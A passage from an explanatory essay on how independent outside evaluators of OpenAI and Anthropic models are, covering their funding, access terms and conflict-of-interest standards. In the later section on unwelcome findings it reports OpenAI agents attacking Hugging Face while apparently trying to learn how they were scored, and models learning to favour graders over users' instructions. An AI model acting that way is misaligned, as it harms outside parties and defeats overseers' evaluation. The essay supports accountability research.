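OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said Altman had overpromised "employee-like access" and that the company wanted "to quietly walk back" the promise. Transluce agrees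 that its access is not comparable to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step.

Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms. It controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model. Outsiders cannot test these models, so the ban covers the findings that would be hardest for them to get elsewhere. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it, but the public will have to trust the committee to do so.

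### The Accenture contract

Anthropic has chosen a business partner, the consulting firm Accenture, as one of its embedded evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's reason for paying was that neither source existed yet.

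The fee is arguably a smaller problem than Accenture's business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a multi-year partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and set up a dedicated business group to help other firms adopt it. According to Stanciuc, no other organisation uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on as large a scale. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious flaw in Claude would therefore be criticising a product that colleagues were helping clients to adopt. That conflict would remain even if a government grant paid for the evaluation.

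Accenture has reasons to want honest results, since its clients and its reputation would suffer if Claude failed. It also has other sources of income, so losing this contract might hurt it less than losing a major donor would hurt a small non-profit. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. To judge whether Accenture meets that test, an outsider would need to know the evaluation fee and how much of the firm's profit comes from selling services built on Claude.

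### Where the non-profits get their money

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on people who own shares in them. Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, in November 2026.

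Few organisations give figures this precise, and the Center for Practical Bioethics, for example, did not. But Transluce counts a donor as a company employee only if the person worked there when they gave the money. The 32 percent would exclude someone who left Anthropic in March and donated Anthropic shares in April, as well as an outside investor or a foundation that such people support. The 38 percent is therefore a minimum for money linked to the two companies.

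These donations also rise and fall with the value of the companies. If Anthropic's value halved and its employees cut their gifts in proportion, Transluce would lose about 16 percent of its revenue without anyone at Anthropic making a threat. An evaluator might prefer not to think about this when writing a report that could lower the company's value, although one report would rarely lower it by half.

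Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, received more than five times as much revenue from Anthropic employees as from OpenAI employees. If its donors' interests affected the assessment, they might make it too harsh. Transluce's rules partly address this risk. It refuses money that comes with editorial control, discloses donations from a developer's competitors when it publishes results, and bars anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it from evaluating that developer's systems.

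The links at METR are less direct. SE Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient is a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but admits having no proof. The known facts show a shared source of money, but not that anyone at METR felt obliged to Anthropic.

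METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier projects that Apollo carried out jointly with OpenAI. Recent collaboration of that kind would count as a disclosable tie by the standards that Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied to social media research.

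Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient, whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, therefore supported an investigation of Anthropic's chief competitor.

Philanthropic money for AI safety may soon depend even more on these companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, though only part of that would go to AI safety. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the companies is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. A fall in those valuations could leave evaluators short of money just when the companies were under pressure to cut safety spending too.

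### A standard for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. It requires that the company under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to a particular evaluation. A checklist includes whether staff also work for the company or its direct competitors.

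In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, leaders of Transluce, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The letter set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, with full editorial control, no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on their findings.
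2. Companies use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to narrow and temporary redactions.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

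The forum released the letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture contract. That contract seems to fail the letter's first condition because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. OpenAI's agreements clearly fail the fifth condition. They also fall short of the third, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, whereas the letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property.

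The letter does not forbid a company from paying its evaluator a fixed fee. The fee does not formally depend on the findings, but whether the company offers another contract might. The fourth condition is meant to address this. So far, no arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI includes a funding mechanism that the company could not end.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, thinks the forum's members are too close to AI companies to count as independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps links between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund, and the evaluators those charities support. People also move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For instance, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member organisation had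 previously advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropic fund.

Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a "reasonable person" who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks how readers would feel if charities funded by oil investors paid the evaluators of oil companies. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the whole structure, whatever individuals intend. Elliott made much the same argument about bioethicists when he compared them to judges.

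The oil comparison is incomplete because many people fund AI safety out of fear of what AI could do. They may have a financial interest in lenient evaluations even though their beliefs incline them towards alarm. Bak-Coleman describes predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he presumably worries about exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. Donors who fear AI may also choose evaluators who share their beliefs. That could affect which risks get attention, although Transluce studies child safety and mental health as well as rogue AI agents.

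In response to the first post, some people involved in the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then criticised the standard in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). His strongest point is that the checklist's employment question covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the company last month or is waiting for a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. Journals such as *PNAS* also ask about the last few years.

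Some outside evaluators have had professional ties to the companies they assess. One member of METR's November team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a METR report assessing OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment there.

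These ties could bias people in different directions. Someone who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the company. Cunningham left OpenAI with complaints about its research, so he might be too severe, if anything. Readers would want to know about either tie. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which suggests that the standard's general duty to disclose conflicts can cover conflicts that aren't on the checklist. But disclosure lets the person stay on the team, and Cain's coin-jar experiments give little reason to think that readers can correct for a disclosed conflict. Recusal would have been safer for an assessment that could affect a company about to sell shares to the public.

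Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's equity stake, but heart specialists' guideline panels go further and bar members with ties to a competing company from voting on the affected recommendations. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An evaluator might not want to jeopardise an offer like that either. According to the report, which Mowshowitz cites, Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good otherwise.

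Two further problems would be harder to fix with a checklist. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get access next time, and donors may own undisclosed stakes in the companies being evaluated. Transluce's policy on employee donations addresses part of the second problem. No evaluator can fix the first alone, because the company decides who gets access. SE Gyges makes the same objection to Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank examiners, pointing out that a bank cannot tell its regulator to leave.

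OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors cover cool-off periods and conflict disclosures. A long enough wait before an assessor could join the company would make a job offer less tempting. It could also shrink a small pool of experts, since many people who can test the newest models learned how at the companies that build them.

### Have evaluators published unwelcome findings?

Evaluators chosen by an AI company can still publish findings that damage it, which suggests they are not simply protecting the company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, with Korbak as its technical contact for both. METR's report, published in August, made OpenAI's safeguards look poor. It described about 700 agents taking part in the attack, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

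The investigation is weaker evidence about METR's independence from Anthropic, since METR's indirect financial links are mostly to that company. METR's review of a report by Anthropic is a better test. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

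METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR published two versions of its review, the original and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Few sponsored researchers let readers compare what they wrote before and after the sponsor responded.

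METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has also produced awkward results. One project found that models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as training went on.

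In both reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research, METR criticised the company's reasoning or thresholds but accepted that the overall risk was low. Those conclusions may have been right, but one would also expect them from an evaluator who felt free to criticise everything except the decision to go ahead. A report that concluded the risk was too high would be a stronger sign of independence, but an honest evaluator cannot write one unless the evidence supports it.

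A few critical reports are better evidence against strong bias than against slight bias. Suppose an unbiased evaluator would publish serious criticism in 60 percent of reviews, and an evaluator who always tried to please the company would do so in 10 percent. Three critical reviews in a row would then be 216 times as likely (6³) to come from the unbiased evaluator. If the alternative were a mildly deferential evaluator who published serious criticism in 50 percent of reviews, they would be only about 1.7 times as likely (1.2³). A reader who initially considered the unbiased and mildly deferential evaluators equally likely would then be 63 percent confident that the evaluator was unbiased.

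To detect a slight bias, researchers could give the same unredacted evidence to two teams, one with ties to the company and one without, and compare their verdicts. They could also compare evaluators' first drafts with the published reports. Either study would be difficult at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose current agreements limit who may see confidential evidence.

### Pooled and government funding

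Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The simplest funding pool would charge every large AI company a fee and let an independent body choose and pay the evaluators, so a company could no longer end an evaluator's income by choosing someone else. The pollution-audit reform in Gujarat combined such a pool with random assignment and repeat measurements.

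Measurements of AI models are easier to repeat than measurements in ethics research. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model deceives its users, and large differences between the two results would need explaining. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and companies guard these closely.

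A funding pool would not by itself guarantee access. An evaluator with a secure income would still have nothing to evaluate if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew its access. Only a law or an enforceable contract could prevent that. SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could already have given an auditor such legal powers without waiting for any government.

If governments funded evaluators, AI companies would no longer directly control the evaluators' income, but governments also deploy AI. Evaluators paid by the Pentagon, for example, would be judging models that the Pentagon wanted to use.
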